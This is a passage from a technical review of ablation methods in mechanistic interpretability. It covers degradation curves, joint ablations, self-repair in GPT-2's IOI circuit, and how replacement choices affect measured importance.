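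Attention heads gave more stable results. Munigety took one head's output from a prompt with the right names and inserted it into the same prompt with different names. The most important head, the tenth head of the tenth layer, restored 102 percent of the original lead on the original prompts, 107 percent with new words and 96 percent with the new frame. This experiment inserts information rather than removing it, so it does not show how much damage ablating the head would do on the new prompts. But it suggests that the reworded task still uses the same heads, even if the selected features contribute less to it.

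For eight names that the autoencoder had not seen in training, none of the ten best original features was the most active. Three other features were the most active instead, one of which responded most strongly to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. Ablating only the original features would have caused little damage on these names, and researchers could have mistaken this for robustness.

A circuit can also stay intact on changed prompts where researchers expect it to fail. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes earlier work on variants of the IOI task for which the supposed algorithm should fail. The network reused every component of the original circuit and only added some connections. That earlier work also found that mean ablation could make the isolated circuit perform better than the complete network, so part of the circuit's apparent success on the variants came from the ablation method.

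### Why some changes exposed an effect and others did not

New prompts can reveal what a component contributes when they remove another way of reaching the right answer. Counting was enough for familiar bracket strings, and only the unfamiliar ones required information about order. Consecutive numbers instead gave most two-stage sorting networks another way to reach the answer, because the first attention layer could handle them alone. Changing the places and objects in the IOI prompts left the same ways of choosing between the names, so the ablations did about as much damage as before. In the question-forming networks, the unfamiliar sentences did distinguish between the two rules, but the candidate heads apparently contributed little to either.

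Smaller margins can cause more errors even when the same components matter, as may have happened with the corrupted images. But low baseline accuracy does not guarantee greater sensitivity. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) pruned and then fine-tuned four Qwen models that turn spoken requests into commands for household devices. Accuracy on simple requests, such as turning off one light, fell 7.7 percentage points for every additional 10 percent of pruning. Accuracy on requests involving several actions or devices started much lower but fell 7.2 points. Accuracy on requests that were only partly possible fell 10.3 points, perhaps because the model had to carry out one part and refuse the other.

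Performance on entirely impossible requests seemed robust for another reason. Removing half of a 4-billion-parameter model with one pruning method raised its refusal rate on possible requests from 7.7 to 80.8 percent, and the pruned model correctly refused 99.9 percent of the impossible ones. This badly damaged model would therefore have scored almost perfectly on a test set of only impossible requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusing is simpler than producing an exact command, so a weakened model may refuse instead.

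Any answer that a damaged network gives by default can cause the same confusion. Suppose a prompt lists red, blue and green, then repeats two of the colours, and the network should supply the third, but after an ablation it always names the last colour on the list. The ablation appears harmless when green is missing, but the network fails whenever blue is missing, as if it had a backup for only one kind of prompt. If each colour is missing equally often, accuracy falls to one third, and the errors show that the network always names the last colour.

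## What gradual and abrupt decline say about a circuit

A degradation curve plots a network's performance against the amount of damage to it. A gradual decline suggests that many components each contribute a little to the performance, while an abrupt one suggests that it depends mostly on a few. But the shape also depends on the prompts, the score and the order of removal, so the same circuit can produce either kind of curve.

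### Drawing a degradation curve

A curve by count plots performance against the number of components removed together. The researcher first needs an order of removal, and can get one by ablating each component alone on half of the prompts and ranking the components by the damage. The researcher then removes them cumulatively on the other half. Removing the largest contributors first shows how few ablations destroy the behaviour, while starting with the smallest shows how many components the network can do without.

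Random removal orders are a useful comparison, but averaging them can produce a gradual curve that no single order shows. Suppose the behaviour depends on only one of twelve heads. In any one order, accuracy stays level until that head is removed, then collapses. After k removals, the head is missing in about k out of every 12 orders, so the average over many orders falls in a straight line. Plotting a few individual orders beside the average makes the collapse visible.

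A curve by dose weakens a fixed set of components instead of removing more of them. If h is a head's usual output and r is the replacement, the researcher substitutes

(1 − α)h + αr

and raises the dose α from 0 to 1. At a dose of 1 this is an ordinary ablation, and higher doses go beyond it.

A single head can produce a gradual dose curve, so a gradual curve is not evidence of a distributed circuit. Suppose one head contributes 6 logits and the rest of the network passes on any weakening in proportion. The head's contribution then falls by 2 logits at a dose of one third and by 4 at two thirds. The count curve for twelve heads that contribute 0.5 logits each would show the same decline.

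### Graceful degradation

The idea that distributed systems fail gradually is central to connectionism, an approach in cognitive science that models the mind with networks of simple units. In *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), Rumelhart, McClelland and colleagues argued that systems which spread their knowledge over many units degrade gracefully, meaning that performance gets steadily worse as more units fail but doesn't break down at any single point. This fits the results from Lashley's rats, whose errors depended more on how much brain tissue he removed than on where it was.

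This argument goes from a system's design to its degradation curve. A researcher running an ablation experiment has to infer the design from the curve, which is harder because other designs can also produce a gradual curve. And a distributed circuit can produce an abrupt curve if the researcher measures only accuracy.

### Twelve equal contributions

Suppose that in the constructed example twelve heads each add 0.5 logits to every margin, and that their contributions add up. On the validation prompts, these 6 logits make up the whole average margin. On the harder prompts, the heads still add 6 logits, but stronger competitors reduce the average margin to 2.

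| Heads removed | Logits lost | Accuracy, validation prompts | Accuracy, harder prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.997% | 91% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.99% | 84% |
| 2 | 1 | 99.96% | 75% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 99.9% | 63% |
| 4 | 2 | 99.6% | 50% |
| 8 | 4 | 91% | 9% |
| 12 | 6 | 50% | 0.4% |

On the validation prompts, removing the first four heads lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while removing the last four lowers it by 41 points. All twelve heads contribute equally, and the curve would look the same if they were removed in any order. Someone who saw only this curve might still conclude that the circuit has spare heads, or that the last four are the important ones. On the harder prompts, accuracy starts to fall when the first head is removed. The average margin falls in a straight line on both sets, from 6 to 0 on the validation prompts and from 2 to −4 on the harder ones.

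Accuracy on the harder prompts declines gradually partly because their margins vary, so different prompts fail after different numbers of removals. Each answer still changes abruptly. For example, the model answers a prompt with a margin of 2.2 correctly after four removals and incorrectly after the fifth. If the margins had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1.5, accuracy would still be 100 percent after three removals, then 50 percent after four and zero after five. A set of prompts with similar margins can therefore produce an abrupt drop in accuracy even when the circuit is distributed.

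### Essential heads, chains and substitutes

Other circuits can supply the same 6 logits in different ways. In the table below, a chain is two heads that work in succession, neither of which is useful without the other. The copying circuit is a chain because the induction head relies on information from a head in an earlier layer. Substitutes are two heads that can each do the job alone.

| Circuit and ablation | Logits lost | Accuracy, validation prompts | Accuracy, harder prompts |
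|---|---|---|---|
| One essential head, removed | 6 | 50% | 0.4% |
| Chain, one head removed | 6 | 50% | 0.4% |
| Chain, both removed | 6 | 50% | 0.4% |
| Full substitutes, one removed | 0 | 99.997% | 91% |
| Full substitutes, both removed | 6 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 80 percent substitutes, one removed | 1.2 | 99.9% | 70% |
| 80 percent substitutes, both removed | 6 | 50% | 0.4% |

The essential head and the chain both fail at the first removal, on either set of prompts. A chain of ten heads would also fail at the first removal, even though the computation is spread over all ten. An abrupt decline therefore shows that the network depends on a component, but not that the component performs the computation alone.

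When heads have full substitutes, removing one head changes neither accuracy nor margin, even on harder prompts, as long as the substitute works on them too. If the substitute restores only 80 percent of the lost contribution, the remaining loss of 1.2 logits barely changes accuracy on the validation prompts but lowers it from 91 to 70 percent on the harder ones.

Even then, the result looks the same as for a head that contributes 1.2 logits and has no substitute. Distinguishing the two requires a joint ablation, which removes both heads at once. The useful quantity is

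interaction = loss from removing both − (loss from removing A + loss from removing B),

measured in logits of margin. For two independent heads that contribute 1.2 logits each, the joint loss is 2.4 and the interaction is zero. For the 80 percent substitutes it is 6 − 2.4 = 3.6, and for the full substitutes it is 6. For the chain it is 6 − 12 = −6. Accuracy is unsuitable for this calculation because it can show an interaction between heads whose contributions simply add up.

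### Four heads in a retrieval task

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, compared single and joint ablations in a small transformer with 51 million parameters. Xu trained the network from six random starts on short stories, some of which included a retrieval task: an early sentence gave a secret code that the network later had to repeat. In one of these networks, four of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out because their outputs became much more varied across prompts just as the network learned the task. When the network had to produce the code, these heads attended to the code's earlier position 42 to 95 times as strongly as to an average position.

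| Heads set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| Head 3 | 83.1% |
| Head 6 | 80.7% |
| Head 14 | 77.2% |
| Head 15 | 59.6% |
| All four | 15.1% |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 84.7% |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 12.9% |

Xu interprets this as redundancy, since no single removal has nearly as large an effect as the joint ablation. The four separate drops add up to 37 percentage points, while the joint ablation causes a drop of 69.

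Part of this difference could come from using accuracy. If the margins are normally distributed and each removal lowers all of them equally, we can convert the accuracies to standard deviations, add the four losses and convert back, which predicts 42 percent accuracy for the joint ablation. The actual 15 percent is much lower, so the heads probably compensate for one another to some extent. The estimate is rough because Xu gives no margins for this experiment. The joint loss could also be larger than it looks, because 15 percent is close to the 13 percent that remains without any first-layer heads.

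The heads also differ greatly in effect, with head 15 alone accounting for two thirds of the summed drops. Xu reports no results for pairs or triples, so the shape of the curve between one removal and four is unknown.

Xu also tested the network on out-of-distribution prompts with longer gaps and distracting tokens. The intact network scored 22.1 percent on them, and 13.2 percent without any first-layer heads, which left about nine points to measure damage. Removing the four circuit heads one at a time caused drops that added up to 9.7 points, and removing them together caused a drop of 9.2. The heads that seemed to back each other up on familiar prompts therefore appear additive on these, probably because the score had so little room to fall. Removing the four comparison heads raised the score to 34.0 percent, a bigger change than any removal from the circuit caused.

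The same unfamiliar prompts were much more useful earlier in training. At step 800, the intact network scored 98.2 percent on familiar prompts and 93.9 percent on unfamiliar ones. Removing the four heads lowered these scores to 39.6 and 18.7 percent, so the drop was about 17 points larger on the unfamiliar prompts. By step 4,000, the stage shown in the table, the intact network had become so much worse on the unfamiliar prompts that they were no longer useful for ranking the heads.

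Another of the six networks had a different circuit. Removing four heads from its last two layers lowered its accuracy from 53 to 27 percent, and removing instead the four first-layer heads that mattered in the other network lowered it to 25 percent. Xu concludes that this network distributes the task over early and late layers. That seems right, but without a joint ablation of all eight heads, it is unclear whether the two groups form a chain or contribute separately.

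### Count curves from larger models

Xu also plotted count curves for models with about a billion parameters, using 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contained a pair A B and ended with another A, so the correct next token was B. Xu ranked the heads by how strongly they attended to the position after the earlier A, and lowered the threshold for removal to remove more of them.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 2,000 |
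|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0 | 4.05% | 81 |
| | 3 | 0.25% | 5 |
| | 6 | 0.05% | 1 |
| | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| OLMo 1B | 0 | 1.00% | 20 |
| | 2 | 0.05% | 1 |

According to Xu, OLMo performs the task with two specialised heads, while Pythia spreads it over six or more. The models' answers only weakly support this contrast, since OLMo kept 5 percent of its correct answers after losing two heads and Pythia kept 6 percent after losing three. The main evidence for a wider circuit in Pythia is therefore the five answers that survived the first removal. Both intact models also failed on at least 95 percent of the sequences, so many of their few correct answers may have had small margins that a moderate loss would erase.

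Random removals made the Pythia result even harder to interpret. Xu removed randomly chosen heads, matching the largest ablation in the number of heads and the layers they came from, and in one draw accuracy rose from 4.05 to 36.05 percent. Eight more draws averaged 8 percent and ranged from 0.65 to 28.3 percent. Xu found no consistent mechanism behind the increases. The average logit of the correct token would show whether the later removals from the circuit did measurable damage.

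The chain pattern appears in these models too. Xu removed eight other heads from Pythia 1B, none of them among the three in the first ablation, that attend mainly to the previous token, and accuracy fell to zero. This is consistent with the copying mechanism. Both groups of heads are essential, so a curve that started by removing either group would look abrupt.

An informal 2026 experiment, also on a copying task, removed sparse autoencoder features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B. It ranked the features by how much more active they were on copying prompts than on matched controls, and removed the highest-ranked first. Its count curve started from a more informative baseline of about 58 percent.

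| Features removed | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 4.7 points |
| 25 | 8.9 points |
| 50 | 10.1 points |

Removing the first five features reduced accuracy by about half a point each, and removing the last 25 reduced it by only about a twentieth of a point each. Removing random sets of 50 features lowered accuracy by less than one point. The curve flattened while accuracy was still near 48 percent, so the floor cannot explain the flattening. Most of the remaining ability must depend on features outside the top 50 or on information that the autoencoder doesn't capture. The curve's shape also depends on how the autoencoder divides the signal into features. With two retrained autoencoders, removing the top 50 features lowered accuracy by 18.8 and 12.2 points.

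### Self-repair

A network can offset some of the damage from an ablation within the same run. Later components compute their outputs from the running sum, so an ablation that changes the sum also changes what they add to it. The part of this change that offsets the damage is called self-repair.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews earlier work on self-repair, in which the rest of a network compensates for an ablated part. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B compensated for one another, and called this the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to rescaling, in which the network divides the running sum of its components' contributions by the sum's size before computing the logits. If an ablation makes the sum smaller, the remaining contributions have more effect. Rushing and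 Nanda also found neurons that normally counteract a particular head, and do so less when the head is missing. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured self-repair in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. In this circuit, three heads called name movers produce much of the increase in the correct name's logit, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads. Gong and colleagues set the three name movers to zero and calculated how much each group of heads added directly to the correct name's lead over the other name.

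| | Intact network | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Actual lead, in logits | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers had contributed 2.52 logits to the correct name's lead, but removing them reduced the lead by only 0.28. The backup heads compensated for 1.11 logits. The other heads compensated for slightly more, 1.16, as they switched from reducing the lead to increasing it. Removing the name movers together with the eight backup heads caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

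To test whether the backups cause the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again and fixed the backups' outputs at their values from the intact network. This prevented the backups from responding, and the lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. Rescaling does not account for most of the backups' response, because they kept about 80 percent of the growth in their measured importance when the rescaling factors were fixed at their original values.

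They also weakened the name movers gradually. In the table below, output size is relative to the intact network, and the last column gives the average additional loss from removing one backup head.

| Dose | Lead, in logits | Output size of backups | Loss from removing a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.583 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 0.25 | 2.502 | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 2.441 | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 0.75 | 2.398 | 1.114 | 0.090 |
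| 1 | 2.357 | 1.150 | 0.104 |

The backups respond even at the lowest dose, and their response changes in nearly even steps as the dose increases. There is no sign that they respond only after the name movers have failed. For random heads, output size rose by only 0.6 percent over the whole dose range.

### Compensation as a fixed opposing influence

Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent self-repair occurs because some components always push against the signal from others, not because the network reacts to damage. When an ablation weakens the signal, the opposing push weakens with it, and the network seems to repair itself.

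Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the margin between the right and the wrong verdict.

Their dose scale runs in the opposite direction from α. Let a be a core neuron's value on a statement, and m the midpoint between that value and its value on the paired statement. They set the neuron to

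m + λ(a − m).

At λ = 1, the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0, it has the same value for both statements, so it no longer indicates which one is true. At λ = −1, it has the value it normally has for the other statement.

At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict. They replaced the component's value with the one it takes on the paired statement, in a network with a matching intervention on the core, and recorded how far the margin fell. Their proposed law is a straight line:

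contribution = own + γλ,

where own is the part that doesn't depend on the core and γ is a fixed slope. They call a component a counterweight if γ is negative, and a relay if it is positive.

For one neuron in Mistral-7B, both own and γ are about −0.4. With the core intact, the neuron lowers the margin by 0.8 logits. When the core carries no information, the neuron lowers the margin by only 0.4, so the margin regains 0.4 logits. When the core carries the opposite signal, the neuron contributes almost nothing. The same formula describes all three cases without a separate repair mechanism.

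Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so this ratio doesn't describe the models as a whole. They fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at λ = ½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation in these measurements, depending on the model. The models' weights provide separate evidence, because components whose input weights more closely matched the core's output direction tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82.

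The straight line is an approximation. A curve through the same three doses predicted the new measurements better, with about one sixth of the line's squared error relative to measurement noise. Beyond λ = −1 the responses level off, so the law doesn't hold for stronger interventions. Most of the evidence comes from a single task.

Ordinary ablations can go well beyond this range. Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so m is 4. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −4 on the true statement, which reverses the signal, and λ = 4 on the false one, which strengthens it. Mean ablation usually lands closer to λ = 0, but not on every prompt. In the IOI circuit, Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation of two name movers fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8 percent of prompt pairs for one head and 40 percent for the other. "Complete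 removal" of a component can therefore change the signal quite differently on different prompts.

### Recruited backups or released opposition

Both accounts can explain why compensation grows with the dose. Gong and colleagues describe backup heads that the network recruits when the name movers fail. Ahmad and colleagues describe a constant relationship that existed before the ablation. The even steps in Gong and colleagues' dose table are evidence against a backup that switches on only after a certain amount of damage, and they fit the linear law well.

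But they don't rule out a dormant backup. Gong and colleagues use one in a proof about the limits of single ablations. In their example, the contribution to the correct answer is

q + (1 − q)b,

where q is the strength of the primary component and b is the activity of the backup. With the primary intact, q is 1, so removing the backup changes nothing. In that state, the backup looks exactly like an irrelevant component, even to a researcher who measures its activity and how the output responds to small changes in it. As q falls, the loss from removing the backup rises in a straight line, as (1 − q)b. The same component can thus be completely dormant at first and still follow a linear law.

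A component's behaviour in the intact network is more informative than whether its response is linear. A head that opposes the correct answer at first and less so later fits released opposition, while one that contributes nothing at first fits a dormant backup. In the intact network, the eight IOI backups together added 0.57 logits in favour of the correct name, so as a group they were neither dormant nor opposed to it. Ahmad and colleagues define counterweights only by slope, so they would count such heads as counterweights if the heads' support for the correct name grows as the name movers weaken.

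Seven of the ten later heads that Ahmad and colleagues tested on the IOI task follow the law, and all seven are counterweights. One of them, a head known to suppress whichever token the model is about to predict, has a slope of −0.89. Five backup heads have slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, which add up to about −0.31. This suggests that most of the compensation comes from weaker suppression. In Gong and colleagues' figures, too, about half of the compensation comes from heads outside the backup group. The two studies measure contributions differently and remove different sets of name movers, so the exact shares can't be compared. Together, they make it likely that weaker suppression and backup heads both contribute to compensation in this circuit.

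Linear compensation leaves no visible trace in a degradation curve. Suppose a head contributes 6 logits and later components restore 80 percent of whatever it loses. The margin falls by 0.6 logits at half dose and by 1.2 at full dose, while accuracy on the harder prompts drops from 91 percent to 82 and then to 70. A head that contributes 1.2 logits with no compensation would produce the same accuracy and margin curves.

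### Matching the measurement to the conclusion

A large enough drop in accuracy shows that an ablation damages the behaviour on the tested prompts, but more specific conclusions require other measurements.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| One component contributes more than another | A larger average loss of margin on the same prompts |
| Many components make similar, separate contributions | Similar losses of margin from single ablations, and joint losses close to their sum |
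| One component can substitute for another | A joint loss of margin greater than the sum of the single losses |
| Two components form a chain | A joint loss of margin smaller than the sum, and close to each single loss |
| A later component offsets the damage | A further loss of margin when the researcher holds that component at its original output |

Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical. The heads of GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs. Testing pairs can also miss redundancy, because if any one of three heads can do a task alone, removing two of them changes nothing. Re-ranking the remaining components after each removal takes less computation and is another way to look for substitutes, since a component whose importance appears only after an earlier removal can then move up the list.

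Gong and colleagues use a similar idea when the main components are already known. They measure how much each remaining head affects the output before and after removing the main components, and rank the heads by the increase. For the three IOI name movers, this takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus one on the intact network. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they ranked heads by single ablation. The top of the list was less accurate, with only four of the eight known backups among the first eight heads. The other four heads in that group may include backups that earlier research missed, since holding all eight at their original outputs reduced the correct name's lead by 0.90 logits.

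## Checks before a drop on hard prompts is believed

Suppose removing a head changes no answers on the validation prompts but lowers accuracy on a harder set from 91 to 75 percent. The head may contribute to the task, with the effect showing up only on the harder prompts because the margins there are smaller. But the head could also do something that any task needs, the network could solve the harder prompts in a different way, or the output that replaced the head's could itself have caused errors. A few more runs can test each explanation.

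### General fragility

When margins are small, almost any disturbance changes some answers. In the constructed example, removing an unrelated head reduces the margin by half a logit, which lowers accuracy on the harder set from 91 to 84 percent. The researcher should therefore also ablate the same number of randomly chosen components, of the same type and in the same layers, on the same prompts. If these controls lower accuracy to 84 percent on average and ablating the head of interest lowers it to 75, only the nine-point difference is evidence that the head matters more than comparable components.

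Removing a component can do more damage than removing matched controls even if the component is not specific to the task. Removing Huang's copying heads, for example, also worsened addition. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They studied five language models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, two-digit addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated the contribution of every head and MLP block. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of the prompts. They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

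They made two comparisons. The first used a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy.

The second used the circuits of the other five tasks:

specificity gap = drop on a task without its own circuit − average drop on that task without another task's circuit.

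With one method of estimating contributions, the average necessity was 0.56, so the circuits mattered far more than random components. But the specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points, meaning that removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Random controls alone would not have revealed this. With a second method, necessity was 0.11 and the gap was 5.4 points.

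The circuits overlapped heavily, mostly because they shared MLP blocks. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt, so the shared neurons typically covered only about 4 percent of the circuit for each prompt.

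Floor and ceiling effects complicate these results. Two ablations that destroy performance on a task get the same accuracy, even if one damages the logits more, and this could account for part of the small gap. All five models scored 100 percent on IOI, and removing the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy unchanged. The circuit may be unimportant, or the models may have had enough margin to answer correctly without it. The study also removed many components at once, including whole MLP blocks, so its results are weaker evidence about single attention heads.

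An experiment on hard prompts should also include the same ablation on an unrelated task. That task should have margins similar to those of the hard prompts, or a general loss may look specific to them. If no task with similar margins is available, the researcher can compare average losses in logits.

Other tokens in the same text can also serve as a comparison. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, kept only a small circuit active at one position of a GPT-2-sized model. This damaged the prediction at that position a quarter as much as keeping a random set of the same size. On each of the next 512 tokens, the two did equal damage, so the circuit did better than the random set only on the prediction it was meant to explain.

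### A different way of solving the new prompts

Harder prompts may change how the network reaches its answer. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examined this for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. According to the usual account, the circuit finds the names in the prompt, suppresses the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Nainani and colleagues wrote prompts on which this procedure should fail. In one variant, they inserted a remark such as "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink, so both names occur twice. In another, the correct name occurs three times.

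The experiment measured the correct name's lead over the other name, first in the intact network and then in the original circuit, with everything outside that circuit replaced by averages.

| Prompts | Lead in intact network, in logits | Lead in original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Correct name twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Correct name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

On the new prompts, the circuit did better than the network it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. Some of the circuit's heads detect repeated names, and the original circuit connects them only to the second mention of the wrong name. The prompts were difficult because the correct name was repeated too, but the ablation averaged out all other connections and hid that repetition, so the heads could suppress only the wrong name.

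When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads. The search added only 10 connections to the original 110 for the first variant and 20 for the second. These connections carry information about the repeated correct name, which makes the heads suppress the right answer too and lowers its lead. With the added connections, the circuits' leads were 1.62 and 0.97 logits, which were 0.50 and 0.25 below the network's own leads. The original circuit's leads had been 0.60 and 1.95 logits above the network's.

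The same head can therefore contribute different amounts on two sets of prompts even when the network uses the same heads on both. Detecting repetition helps on the original prompts, but on the new ones it also does harm, so removing one of these heads might reduce the margin less, or even increase it. A difference in the size of the drop between the two sets is not enough to show that the network is using a new mechanism.

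Nainani and colleagues also found that the order of the names affected difficulty, which the prompts were not designed to test. The network did better when the correct name came first, and one early head attended mainly to whichever name came first. If a harder set puts the wrong name first more often than the validation set does, this head could look important because of the name order. Balancing the order in both sets prevents this.

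A researcher can look for a change of mechanism by ablating each component separately on both sets of prompts and comparing the full rankings by loss of margin. Similar rankings suggest that the network uses the same components on both sets. Different rankings are harder to interpret, because circuit searches often give different results even when the computation is the same.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* demonstrates this with a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, or from a mixture. Three searches for each model and word set produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 percent of their combined connections, and two from different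 bands shared 36.6 percent. Repeating the search on the same kind of words therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching between rarer and more common words.

The study then tested whether the remaining differences mattered. It started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on every kind of word. Accuracy in the other conditions rose 81 to 97 percent as much as in the condition where the search had found the connections. So these connections helped with copying in general.

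A negative result like this is informative only if the test can detect real differences. The check used small transformers trained on a task with two rules. The network had to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six networks where direct ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components, the same procedure found different circuits with different functions. The copying test could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, and it did not examine differences between features within a component.

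Researchers should test whether circuits transfer in both directions. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the two rarer word-frequency bands scored 92.1 percent on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7 percent on rarer words. Someone who tested only from common to rare words could conclude that rare words need their own mechanism. The study attributes the difference to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits had more connections and included many of those in the other circuits.

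The search method can affect the circuit found more than the prompts do. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number in at least one of them. Their two methods gave circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods gave circuits for different tasks with an overlap of 0.56. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts can also markedly change the circuit a search returns. Before comparing circuits from easy and hard prompts, a researcher should therefore repeat the search on each set with the same method to see how much the results vary between repeats.

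### Damage from the replacement

An ablation removes information, which Li and Janson call deletion, and puts something else in its place, which they call spoofing. If a copying head's output is replaced with its output on a prompt that has "paper" instead of "stone", the rest of the network loses the right word and receives evidence for a wrong one. A replacement can also conflict with information from other components and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

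To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on the task. They find this constant by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest value.

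Li and Janson measured the loss from ablating each component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. At the median, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7 percent of the loss from resample ablation and 33.0 percent of the loss from mean ablation. By this standard, most of the damage measured with these three methods for a typical component came from the replacement rather than from the missing information.

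A replacement calculated on easier prompts can add to the drop on harder ones. Suppose a researcher replaces a head's output with its average over lists of four words while the network copies from a list of 32. The average may contain information about short lists, which is harmless on the validation prompts but misleading on the harder ones. Calculating a separate average for each set avoids this mismatch. If the drop on the harder prompts is smaller with the new average, part of the original drop came from the old replacement.

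Different replacements also test for different contributions. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides a head's output into its average over prompts and its deviation from that average on each prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the IOI task, the correct answer is always a name, so zero ablation can damage the part of the network that makes the model produce a name. Mean ablation over similar prompts leaves that part mostly intact.

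Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, illustrate this with a tiny transformer built by a program rather than trained. The model calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries the position of each character, which is the same for every prompt. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. Both results are correct, because resample ablation tests whether the model needs information from the connection that varies between prompts, while zero ablation tests whether it needs any information from the connection.

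Miller and colleagues also varied how they tested the IOI circuit, whose discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 percent of the network's lead. The score rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and also fell when they ablated at every position in the text instead of only those outside the circuit. Even with the method fixed, scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

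The order of averaging can change the score, especially on hard prompts. Suppose the intact network has leads of 4 and 0.5 logits on two prompts, and the circuit has leads of 3 and 1. Averaging the leads first gives 2 logits for the circuit and 2.25 for the intact network, a score of 89 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5 percent. Harder prompts have more leads close to zero, where a small change in logits produces a large change in the percentage, so it is safer to report losses in logits.

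In later studies, different ablation methods agree more on large effects than on small ones. Li and Subramani repeated their ablations of heads and MLP blocks with averages instead of zeros, and the drops in accuracy correlated at 0.97 with the original ones. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that zero and mean ablation identified the same group of components as most important for factual recall in GPT-2 small. The choice of method made more difference in the harder task of finding backup heads in the IOI circuit by single ablations. Gong and colleagues found that a known backup ranked above another head 60 percent of the time with zero ablation, 69 percent with resample ablation and 75 percent with mean ablation.

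*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a small effect that other ablation methods did not reproduce. With resample ablation, the connections found for one frequency band helped that band 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than the others. With zero ablation, the difference was at most 1.2 points, though the accuracy of some models had fallen so close to chance that the study could hardly have detected a difference. Mean ablation left accuracy higher, and the difference was not significant in any model. If a conclusion depends on a difference of this size, it is essential to run at least two kinds of ablation.

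A researcher can also check whether the replacement resembles anything the network normally produces. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), many common interventions push internal vectors outside their natural range. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures the distance between a replacement a and the component's ordinary outputs, whose average is μ and whose covariance matrix is Σ:

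D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

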